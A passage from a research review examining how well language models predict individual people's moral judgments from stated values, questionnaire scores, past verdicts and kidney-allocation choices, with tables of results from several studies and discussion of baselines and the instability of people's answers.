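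The same kind of statement was almost useless for predicting verdicts on comments in the hate speech data. The value answers together supplied 0.005 nats of information, and political affiliation supplied 0.001. The most informative background answer, how important religion is to the rater, supplied 0.010, while up to four past verdicts supplied 0.047. This comparison is one of the paper's most relevant to this report's question because the raters gave the background answers themselves.

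### What an inferred profile captures

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether a few shared profiles could replace the individual ones. They took 100 profiles, selected a small set that together best predicted the raters' judgments, and assigned each new rater to the profile that best fit their earlier ratings. On toxicity, individually written profiles kept 71% of the information in past ratings, while two shared profiles kept 60% and eight kept 93%.

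One of the two shared profiles describes a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other a strong reaction to negativity and hate speech. Much of the information useful to the decoder was therefore whether the rater is lenient or strict, which is the general component in Ahn and colleagues' terms. For hate speech, by contrast, two shared profiles did not help and eight kept only 46%, so more of the useful information concerned what in particular a rater objects to.

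The decoder's predictions reflect what a profile means. Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini an item, two profiles and the two sets of predictions the decoder had made from them, and asked it to match each profile to its predictions. Gemini was correct between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. In one item, about choosing not to get a vaccine, the decoder gave "immoral" a probability of 94% with a profile that puts the collective good first, and "moral" a probability of 92% with one that stresses individual liberty.

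None of this shows that the profile describes what the person values. Someone who rates a crude joke as harmless might believe in free speech, find the joke funny, or be hurrying through a dull task. All three could produce the same ratings, so the encoder's account of the reason is a guess. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this an identification problem, because a description can predict well without matching any stable value, and recommends checking such descriptions with people. Sorensen and colleagues left that check to future work, along with asking people how well represented they feel by their profiles.

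### ValuePrism's raters are not people

ValuePrism has by far the best results in the table and looks like the dataset closest to moral case-level judgment, but its results are not evidence about predicting individuals. Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in the data, rather than each person, as one of the 4,500 "raters". A rater's "ratings" are the verdicts on various situations that follow from that value, right or duty. Keeping 94% of the information in a profile is a good test of the encoder, because it requires inferring from a list of verdicts which value lies behind them.

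The researchers know the true profile of each of these raters, because it is the original value, right or duty. Given that profile, the decoder reached 80.1% accuracy and 0.358 nats, better than with 32 past verdicts. So a stated value can be better evidence than past verdicts when the judge has only one value and always applies it, whereas a person judging the bedside lie has at least two values.

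### Self-written and inferred profiles of the same people

The obvious next experiment is to ask people to write their own value profiles, use a model to infer other profiles from their past verdicts, and give both to the same model to predict new verdicts, but few datasets allow this. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) aimed to compare people's reviews of particular products with their descriptions of their general preferences. It found no dataset in which people had supplied both, so it used language models to write the "self-described" preferences from the reviews.

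The chatbot data used by Sorensen and colleagues come close to allowing this comparison, because the participants also described themselves in writing. These self-descriptions supplied 0.006 nats of information about which of two answers a person would prefer. Participants' own instructions for how a model should behave supplied 0.011, their stated preferences 0.004, and the inferred profiles 0.020. The inferred profiles supplied the most, but participants gave fewer than six ratings each on average, and the uncertainty is about as large as the differences. Past ratings supplied less information than the profiles written from them, which is another sign of noise.

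*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, but of communication style rather than values. Twenty employees of one organisation rated themselves on a 92-item questionnaire. A language model also filled it in for each of them, using 90 days of their work messages and meeting transcripts. The researchers converted both sets of scores into style descriptions and had a model write replies in ten workplace scenarios. Participants then ranked the replies without knowing which was which.

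| Basis of the reply | Ranked first | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile inferred from messages | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| No personal information | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| Profile from self-ratings | 25.0% | 2.95 |

People judged generic replies to be more like them than replies based on their self-ratings. The inferred condition also included short extracts showing how the person had behaved, which may account for some of its advantage. The study had only 20 participants, so the result could differ with other people.

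The review sessions suggest one reason self-ratings might mislead a model. After seeing the evidence from their messages, participants moved their self-ratings at least part of the way towards the inferred score in about 18% of reviews. Some decided they had been too hard on themselves, and others noticed that they had described how they wished to appear. But participants rejected the inferred score in about 35% of reviews, so the messages weren't a reliable guide to the person either.

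Self-descriptions can improve more recent models' predictions, but only slightly. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the company Artificial Societies, used a part of Twin-2K-500 in which people write about who they aspire to be, ought to be and actually are. The typical participant wrote 117 words in total. Nine models predicted how 430 of these people answered classic judgment problems, first from demographics alone and then with the person's text added. The researchers scored error from 0 to 1 and ran each condition twice.

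Gemini 3.8 Flash benefited most from the text, with error falling by 0.030 in the first run and 0.026 in the second. Error fell by 0.014 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.010 for Claude Opus 5, while Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout did worse with the text. Chidichimo and colleagues also had a model reorganise each text under headings such as values, moral foundations and decision style. This helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 4 Scout, but Claude and Gemini did better with the original words. Adding people's earlier survey answers to the reorganised text brought Gemini's reduction in error to 0.047 and 0.041 in the two runs, and Claude's to 0.027 and 0.028. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

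Self-written text does better when people write it for the task. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 people without programming experience built personal filters for comments on videos about gun control. Each spent up to 15 minutes labeling example comments and up to 15 describing what they wanted removed. The descriptions produced more accurate filters than the labels. That reverses Sorensen and colleagues' ranking, but the labels went to a simple statistical classifier and the descriptions to GPT-4, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the type of evidence. The descriptions were also quite concrete, since participants had already judged 100 comments from the same videos, could include examples, and could revise their wording after seeing which comments it removed.

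People may also know things about their future verdicts that their past ones don't reveal. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do, even though such systems learn from the ratings of many users. A person making such a prediction can consider the details of a particular item, whereas someone rating the importance of honesty from 1 to 7 has no specific case to consider.

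## Moral questionnaires and verdicts on moral dilemmas

Moral psychologists have standard measures of both stated values and case-level judgments, so they can collect both from the same people. The table lists two widely used questionnaires and two kinds of case.

| | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" | Rates how relevant this is to right and wrong |
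| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Someone who thinks it very important to help the people around them | Rates how similar this person is to them |
| Moral vignette | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | Rates how wrong this is |
| Everyday dilemma | A close friend's birthday party clashes with preparing for a work presentation | Decides whether to go |

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which traces moral intuitions to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. People rate the relevance of considerations like the one in the table, then agree or disagree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." The developers meant this second part to cover judgments in context, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*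 points out that its items are general too. In a newer version, the MFQ-2, people rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also uses this format in its language-model prompts.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire is less direct, because people compare themselves with a description of a person instead of rating a principle. The short version has 21 items for ten values, so each value's score depends on only two or three answers.

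The vignette is one of 116 that Kirgis (2025) put to language models in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. Each describes a violation of a single foundation. The vignettes about harm involve strangers, so that loyalty doesn't affect the judgment. Judgments of such vignettes are the easiest to predict from a questionnaire, because a person's care score only has to reflect how much cruelty bothers them. But in the birthday dilemma, the person has to weigh one value against another.

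### How accurate could questionnaire scores be?

Even for vignettes, measurement error limits what the scores can predict. Psychologists often estimate this error with Cronbach's alpha, which rises as people answer the items on one topic more consistently, up to a maximum of 1. In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire had an alpha of 0.79 for purity (another name for sanctity) and 0.71 for loyalty, but only 0.55 for fairness and 0.38 for care. The researchers attribute low alphas to the questionnaire's breadth, since answers to items that cover many aspects of care need not correlate strongly.

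Verdicts on vignettes can be more consistent. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used three vignettes per foundation, and verdicts on those about emotional harm had an alpha of 0.88. In one of these, a woman comments aloud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans.

The correlation between two measures cannot normally exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If we treat the two alphas as reliabilities, the highest correlation to expect between care scores and verdicts on emotional harm is √(0.38 × 0.88), or about 0.58. This estimate is rough because the alphas come from different groups of people and alpha can understate the reliability of a broad questionnaire.

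A correlation of 0.58 would be high by the standards of this field, but it allows only moderate accuracy on a yes/no verdict. Suppose that half of all people condemn an act, and that both the questionnaire scores and the harshness of people's judgments follow a bell curve. A researcher who predicts "wrong" for everyone with an above-average score will be right with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

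where *r* is the correlation between score and harshness. For *r* = 0.58 this is 70%. For *r* = 0.3 it is 60%, and for 0.197, the average correlation in the mega-study of digital twins, it is 56%.

The scores help even less when most people agree. If 80% condemn the act and the correlation is 0.3, the best prediction is that everyone except the lowest-scoring 1 in 400 will call it wrong, so accuracy stays at 80%, the same as the modal baseline. A correlation of 0.58 would raise accuracy to about 82%.

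Better measurement would not remove every obstacle. Someone can consider loyalty highly relevant to morality and still not judge a disloyal employee harshly. An item about respect for authority also does not specify whether the authority is a parent, a boss or a police officer.

People can also rate every foundation as important. The study with the low alphas therefore added a task in which people had to choose quickly between pairs of moral descriptions. These choices explained variation in political attitudes that the study's other predictors did not, which suggests that people's priorities contain information beyond their separate ratings.

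### When a person's values conflict

The Portrait Values Questionnaire might seem better suited to dilemmas, since Schwartz's theory is about how people prioritize values. If a woman scores higher on benevolence than on achievement, a simple prediction is that she will go to her friend's party instead of preparing for work.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used the same rule for a different purpose in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Their 121 participants from the US and UK completed the 21-item questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two Schwartz values against each other. In each dilemma, the researchers counted the option that matched the higher-scoring of the two values as the one the participant's values favoured.

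They don't report how often participants would have chosen that option. They used the scores to design AI advisors and say they did not use them to predict people's responses, because one value can motivate different actions and one action can serve different values.

The researchers' selection of dilemmas still shows how hard such predictions would be. They began with 200 everyday dilemmas and had two language models match each to a pair of opposing Schwartz values. Only 18 met all the conditions, which included both models naming the same pair and rating the fit as high. Some dilemmas failed for unrelated reasons, such as not being open to reasonable disagreement, but few fit clearly as a conflict between two Schwartz values.

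For each dilemma, the team generated four pieces of advice, one for each combination of value and option. In the birthday dilemma, one reply appeals to care for the friend as a reason to go, and another appeals to the same care as a reason to stay at home, because a friendship lasts longer if you don't overextend yourself. The team kept only dilemmas for which human annotators could identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85% of the time. Putting benevolence first therefore does not settle a participant's decision, because either choice can have a recognisably benevolent reason.

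About a third of participants also had weak priorities, with an average gap of less than 1.04 points between the two competing scores on the six-point scale. With so few items per value, slightly different answers could reverse some of these rankings and change the predicted decision.

Participants then chose which of three advisors they would want to ask. The most popular, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's higher-scoring value but recommended the option that the scores did not favour. An advisor that matched both the value and the favoured option got 31%, and one that matched only the option got 29%. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative that starts from their own values. The scores may also have sometimes mispredicted which option the participant preferred, so that the advisor that supposedly disagreed with the participant actually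 agreed. The study lacks the participants' own decisions, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

### Agreement above chance without prediction

Ohba and Ishikawa, in *To What Extent Can LLM Reproduce Human Decision-Making?*, gave a language model part of each respondent's survey data and had it predict the respondent's remaining judgments. The data came from Japan and the United States and included demographics, MFQ-2 answers, choices in social dilemmas about whom or what to sacrifice, and answers to personal moral dilemmas.

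With some combinations of inputs, the model agreed with respondents more often than chance, but Ohba and Ishikawa conclude that this agreement reflected bias rather than prediction. In some conditions, the inputs included choices in other dilemmas as well as abstract answers.

A biased model can beat chance in the same way the modal baseline does. If most respondents reject sacrificing one person to save several, a model that leans against the sacrifice regardless of what it is told about the respondent will match most of their verdicts.

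Language models have moral leanings of this kind. Kirgis compared the ratings of 21 models with the average ratings of a nationally representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. Within each company's range, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis tested models released up to early 2025 and did not have them imitate anyone, so the bias could be larger or smaller when a current model simulates a person.

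Models also favour particular values when they explain their verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the values that models mentioned, but only 5.5% of those that people mentioned. If a person's questionnaire answers don't settle a dilemma, a model may favour autonomy by default. This would make its predictions more accurate for people who also favour autonomy and less accurate for people who don't, and the average accuracy would show neither effect.

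Models may also have difficulty inferring a person's verdicts from their questionnaire answers. Kirgis cites an earlier study in which language models gave their own answers to both the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the vignettes, and the two sets of answers were inconsistent. If a model's answers to abstract questions don't reliably predict its own verdicts, there is little reason to assume that it can use a person's answers to predict that person's verdicts.

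### Learning about people through a role-playing game

Some researchers have responded to the limits of questionnaires by watching how people make decisions. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) argue that people often cannot state their values until a difficult situation tests them. They had ten people, aged 21 to 66, play a role-playing game about online privacy and security.

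Before the game, players described themselves and wrote down any principles that guided them online, such as avoiding social media to protect their privacy. They then faced a series of dilemmas in groups. In one, a concierge asked for help with passwords and email while the players were investigating a scam. Players recorded their decisions and reasons in a diary, and afterwards discussed how the game compared with their own lives.

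A few days later, the players answered ten yes/no questions about new situations. One asked whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get half off their next purchase at a café. The researchers then had GPT-4o predict the answers with three different set-ups:

| What GPT-4o received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The player's records | 51% |
| The records and a description of the game | 68% |
| The records, a description of the game, and instructions and background for an anthropological analysis | 81% |

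In the last set-up, GPT-4o first wrote a narrative profile of each player. It was instructed to look for tensions in the player's behaviour and consider how past experiences and the group had influenced their decisions, rather than assign fixed traits.

The 81% accuracy is high compared with the other results on individuals, but only ten players took part and each answered ten questions, so every percentage point is a single prediction. More importantly, the researchers don't compare the result with the modal baseline. Several questions offered a small reward or convenience in return for a privacy risk, and all the players had recently taken part in a game about online scams. If most of them said no to most offers, a program that always predicted "no" would also have done well.

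The improvement from 51% to 81% could have the same cause. One player shared personal data readily early in the game but later became warier. Given only her records, GPT-4o predicted that she would enter her card details on an unfamiliar website. The other two set-ups correctly predicted that she would refuse, and the fullest one explained that she now trusted only official channels. This change may have been specific to her, or most players may have learned the same caution from the game. If most did, a model that predicted more caution from everyone would have gained accuracy without telling the players apart.

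The game did show how self-descriptions can mislead. Some players who had called themselves cautious took risks and realised it only afterwards. Another player, with a background in law enforcement, claimed to know a lot about online security but said they would scan the QR code without checking where it came from. GPT-4o correctly predicted only four of this player's ten answers from the records alone, and six with either of the fuller set-ups.

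Other verdicts depended more on past experience than on values. One player refused to report a phishing attempt to the police because an institution had neglected them before. A questionnaire score for respect for authority might have helped predict this decision, but it would not have shown the reason. The records combined such experiences with stated principles and actual choices, so the 81% is only weak evidence of how well the principles would have worked alone.

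### Models trained on one person's verdicts

A more direct approach is to leave out values and train a model on a person's verdicts. In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, Deng, Wang and colleagues collected yes/no answers from 200 people, each of whom judged 300 everyday dilemmas from a pool of about 600. They first trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on the choices of 120 participants. They then trained a separate copy further for each person on about 200 of that person's verdicts.

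The group model correctly predicted 60.2% of individuals' verdicts and the personal models 63.4%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points, though Deng and colleagues elsewhere report an average improvement of 2 points. By either figure, about 200 verdicts on similar dilemmas added very little accuracy. They don't compare the models with the most common human answer to each dilemma, which could be more accurate than both. Part of the remaining error may come from people who would answer differently if asked again.

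The improvement came from the most divisive dilemmas. Where participants largely agreed or were moderately divided, the personal models did slightly worse than the group model. Information about an individual should matter most on the most divisive dilemmas, because the majority's answer is wrong for almost half of the people.

A second experiment measures the individual-level signal more cleanly. For pairs of participants, the researchers selected dilemmas on which the two personal models predicted opposite answers. They then checked what the two people said:

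| How the researchers chose the dilemmas | The two people disagreed | Share of disagreements in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Personal models | 43% | 77% |
| A model without this training | 37% | 48% |

The accuracy of the predictions follows from these figures. If both people give the same answer, exactly one of the two predictions is correct. If they disagree, both predictions are correct or both are wrong. The personal models were therefore right about 62% of the time (0.43 × 0.77 + 0.57/2). The same calculation gives 49% for the model without the training.

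Predicting the majority answer has no advantage in this test, which is to identify which of two people answers yes and which answers no. If the two always disagreed, giving the same prediction for both would be right half the time. When they did disagree, the personal models got the direction right in about three cases out of four. The models had clearly learned something about individuals, but from example judgments, and they were tested on dilemmas chosen because their predictions differed.

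### Matching the spread of opinion

Value profiles can look much more successful when researchers measure how well a model reproduces the range of opinion in a group. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* draws on a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had declined to pay for a brother's graduate degree. The dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts from commenters, each classified as "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

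The researchers had language models judge each dilemma as many times as commenters had, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. The best ordinary method, which combined answers from a panel of models, had an average gap of 22 percentage points. A gap of that size would occur if 60% of commenters judged an action acceptable, compared with 82% of the panel's answers. On the most divisive dilemmas the panel's gap was 31 points, partly because models tended to give the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

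To produce more varied answers, the researchers gave the models value profiles:

1. They identified the values that commenters appealed to when explaining their verdicts, and grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values.
2. For each topic, they estimated how often people appealed to each value, using the frequencies across all topics as a starting point.
3. For every human verdict on a dilemma, they drew a profile at random from the distribution for its topic. A profile might contain three values with different weights.
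4. The model judged the dilemma once with each profile, and the researchers calculated the share of "acceptable" verdicts.

The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. But the researchers only used as many profiles as there were commenters and did not match each profile to a particular commenter.

As with Wang and colleagues' shuffled answers, even a perfect match with the group would not show how well the model predicts individuals. Suppose that 60 out of 100 commenters find an action acceptable, and that the model, given 100 random profiles, also produces exactly 60 "acceptable" verdicts, so the gap is zero. If each commenter is then paired with one of these verdicts at random, both will be "acceptable" in 36% of pairs and both "unacceptable" in 16%, so the model will be correct for 52% of people. Predicting "acceptable" for everyone would be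 correct for 60%.

The same is true for any split. If a share *p* of people find the action acceptable, random pairing gives an accuracy of *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never higher than the modal baseline. Varied answers make the simulated group more realistic, but they make predictions about its members less accurate unless the model assigns those answers to the right people.

The values in these profiles also differ from the stated values needed for prediction, because commenters mentioned them while defending a verdict they had already given. A woman who excuses the poster for not funding his brother's degree may appeal to autonomy because it suits this case, even if she would not rate autonomy highly on a questionnaire.

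The researchers also tried profiles based on the six moral foundations instead of the 60 values, but these did not improve on the panel of models. They suggest that the foundations are too broad to guide verdicts on specific dilemmas. This is only indirect evidence against using Moral Foundations Questionnaire scores to predict verdicts, since these profiles did not describe real individuals either. A direct test would collect each commenter's own scores and check whether the model predicts their verdicts better with those scores than with somebody else's.

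## Choosing who receives a kidney

In a kidney allocation dilemma, two patients need a transplant, only one kidney is available, and the respondent chooses who gets it. The patients differ in a few attributes, such as age, drinking, general health and number of dependents. This makes it easier to tell which detail decided a person's verdict than in everyday dilemmas, which come as stories. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version in which the patient who misses out is likely to die within a year.

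One of their pairs looks like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32 | 18 |
| Child dependents | 2 | 0 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 0 |

Many people think that younger patients should come first because they have more life ahead of them. Many also think that a parent's survival matters for the children's sake. Someone who holds both views and is choosing between an 18-year-old and an older parent of two must decide whether the two children outweigh the 14-year age difference. A stated value such as "I'd give some priority to parents" is too vague to determine that choice. Language models also differ in their default answers. In 60 runs, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent 97% of the time.

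### Twenty past choices in a prompt

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models could predict a person's choices from that person's earlier ones. They used data that McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) had collected for *Indecision Modeling*, in which each respondent judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. For each of 132 respondents, the model received 20 choices as examples and predicted the other 20 as if it were that person. Respondents had to choose a patient in one version of the data but could flip a coin instead in the other.

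The table gives each model's accuracy without and with the examples. The last two rows show conventional models that the researchers fitted separately to each person's 20 choices.

| | Forced choice: without | Forced choice: with | Coin flip allowed: without | Coin flip allowed: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% | 51.6% | 54.5% |
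| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% | 44.5% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% | 48.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% | – | 71.1% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% | – | 76.1% |

The examples changed the eight language models' average accuracy from 58.6% to 58.4% on forced choices, and from 46.5% to 47.8% when respondents could flip a coin. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained six or seven points, but DeepSeek-V3 lost about five. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

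Some of the neural network's 82% accuracy reflects preferences that people share. Each person saw different pairs, so the most common answer to each pair can't serve as a baseline, but another experiment by Dickerson and colleagues provides a substitute. They pooled 30 choices from each of the 132 people, fitted the same two kinds of model to them, and tested the models on each person's remaining ten choices. On forced choices, the pooled decision tree reached 77.6% and the pooled network 76.6%. A single model for everyone therefore gets about 77% right, and fitting a network to each individual adds roughly six points. This comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different test choices.

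When respondents could flip a coin, the personal network's advantage over the pooled one was larger, at almost ten points. Perhaps people differ more in how willing they are to flip a coin than in which patient they prefer.

Even when given 20 of a person's own choices, the language models were at least 12 points less accurate than a single rule applied to everyone. Their main failure on forced choices was therefore mispredicting what people in general prefer, rather than missing what was distinctive about each person.

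### Why fitting worked and prompting didn't

Fitting works because each choice limits how much one attribute can count relative to another. Suppose a woman's choices depend on a weighted sum of age and dependents, and she picks a 32-year-old with two children over a childless 18-year-old. For her, two children outweigh 14 years of age, so one child is worth more than 7 years. She then picks a childless 18-year-old over a 55-year-old with two children. The 37-year difference outweighs two children, so one child is worth less than 18.5 years.

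From these two choices, we can predict that she would pick a childless 32-year-old over a 55-year-old with one child, because the age difference is 23 years. With only three attributes, 20 choices can narrow the exchange rates a lot. A fitting program finds these rates by adjusting its numbers until they reproduce as many of the choices as possible.

A language model that reads the same choices in a prompt has to infer the exchange rates without any such procedure. Dickerson and colleagues didn't test why this failed, but their other results suggest some reasons. One is that several models had rigid priorities of their own, and a strict order of priorities has no exchange rates for the examples to correct. In a related task with age, drinking and health, both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of the other attributes, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured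 the lighter drinker.

Some models' choices also depended on the order of the patients, which should not matter. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36% of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 21%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed theirs.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-14B, a fairly small language model, on 3,960 pooled choices. Its accuracy on forced choices rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, about the same as the pooled decision tree, so the text format was not the obstacle. Sorensen and colleagues had trained their decoder on other raters to use past ratings, which may also explain why those ratings were the strongest evidence in most of their datasets.

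Dickerson and colleagues prompted the model only for a selection in a fixed format. They did not try having it work out the person's priorities first. They also did not try having a model write and run code to fit a small network to the 20 choices, which would avoid the problem.

### When people would rather flip a coin

McElfresh and colleagues first ran a small study to find out what people mean when they decline to choose. They gave 15 kidney decisions to two groups. The 62 people in one group could answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%). The 60 people in the other group had to choose a patient.

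Many people who ask for a coin flip apparently lean toward one patient but don't want to make the decision. If they had no preference, they would split evenly when they had to choose, and the more popular patient would get about 77% of the votes. In the second group, which had to choose, that patient got 83%. Assuming that the groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient.

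McElfresh and colleagues turn several possible reasons into mathematical models. In each, a person assigns a value to each patient and has a threshold for hesitating:

- Difference. The person hesitates when the gap between the two values is smaller than the threshold.
- Desirability. The person hesitates when both patients fall below the threshold, or when both are above it, so that neither or both seem to deserve the kidney.
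- Conflict. The person hesitates unless one patient is better on every attribute by at least the threshold.

These explanations lead to different predictions. Someone whose weights clearly favour the 18-year-old over the parent of two has no reason to hesitate under the first explanation, but under the third she may still want to flip a coin because the parent has more dependents. In that case, knowing her exact weights would not be enough to predict her answer.

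Language models seldom chose to flip a coin when Dickerson and colleagues offered that option. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other ways of declining to choose, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely declined to choose.

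Fine-tuning on human answers made models flip the coin more often, but more than 60% of their flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A model can learn roughly how often people hesitate without learning which decisions make a given person hesitate.

### Asking the same people again

Dickerson and colleagues report no retest figures for their 132 respondents, but Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people judge the same pairs of kidney patients repeatedly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and attributes in a different order. The larger of the two studies analyzed 52 people's judgments and showed each repeated pair twice per session.

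Boerstler and colleagues measure stability as the share of occasions on which a person chose the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. Test-retest agreement, the chance that a person's answers on two occasions match, is lower, at about *s*² + (1 − *s*)² for someone with stability *s*. The last column of the table gives average agreement, estimated with this formula from the spread of stability scores they report.

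| Repeated pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability | Estimated test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99% or more | 98–99% |
| Hard pair 1 | 63% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard pair 2 | 53% | 86% | 81% |
| Hard pair 3 | 72% | 88% | 83% |

In the second hard pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. The other would gain 20 years but has no dependents, has waited three years and is obese.

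The easy pairs are nearly useless for a benchmark, because predicting the popular answer is already right 99% of the time. On the hard pairs, information about the individual could improve predictions, but these are also the pairs on which people contradict themselves. A simulation that was right 75% of the time on the second hard pair would have a normalised gain of (75 − 53) / (81 − 53), or about 0.79, even though 75% seems mediocre next to a perfect score. A benchmark that collects only one answer per person can't distinguish such a simulation's errors from the person's inconsistency.

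Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (on the second pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). Boerstler and colleagues also estimated each person's weights and used them to score the two patients. Choices were less stable when the scores were closer (on the hard pairs, the correlation between score gap and stability was 0.43). Answers to these close calls are the most useful to a fitting program because they are the most informative about exchange rates, but they are also the least reliable.

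The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from imprecise fitting, since models of an artificial respondent who applied one rule perfectly agreed on only 89%. The seven-point gap between same-person and different-person agreement is about as large as the six points that fitting models to individuals added in Dickerson and colleagues' data, though the two figures measure different things.

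A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates of change. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The researchers trained a separate small neural network on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The networks outperformed a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that was fine-tuned on everyone's choices together.

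Moral judgments outside medicine are about as changeable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, using a 1–7 scale, and rate them again 6–8 days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. According to a summary on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions (*How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 2022), 49% of ratings changed on average, but people made a judgment in one week that they did not make in the other only 14% of the time. A benchmark that requires an exact match on such a scale would therefore count about half of people's own second answers as errors.

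Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's abstract answers on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were about as stable as their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. When their judgments changed, the change was rarely easy to explain by reasons they had found in the meantime.

### How people make up their rules

Some of this instability may arise because people work out what they think while choosing. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. The interviewers first asked which attributes should matter, then presented three pairs of patients and asked for reasons.

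Participants who agreed that a factor mattered often had different reasons for it or applied it differently. Most thought time on the waiting list was important, but some saw it as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of suffering, and others as a matter of fairness. Several gave it weight only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live 5–10 years on average. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others thought dependents mattered only if they were young. Half of the participants used a threshold or other non-linear rule like these, which a simple weighted sum does not capture.

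Participants also simplified hard decisions. They ignored small differences, then often decided by one remaining attribute or by counting points for each patient. In one pair from Boerstler and colleagues' study, an underweight patient with a dependent would gain 10 more years of life, and a patient without a dependent would gain 20. Twelve participants chose the first patient and eight chose the second. One participant decided by the years of life. Another thought that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer.

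During the conversation, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but began to treat it as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. A simulation that relied on this person's opening statement would have ignored something that influenced the decision. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said they might judge differently with more information about the patients.

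In the survey of 404 people, those with stable answers gradually came to rely more, over the sessions, on the attribute that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether these participants were clarifying their priorities or getting tired. A simulation should learn from the choices that represent people best, which are the later ones if they were clarifying their priorities and the earlier ones if they were getting tired.

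### Stated weights and weights implied by choices

Researchers can use kidney decisions to compare what people say matters with what their choices imply. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, many participants said that assigning weights to attributes best described how they decided. When asked for the weights, however, these participants could say only which attributes counted for more, not how much more.

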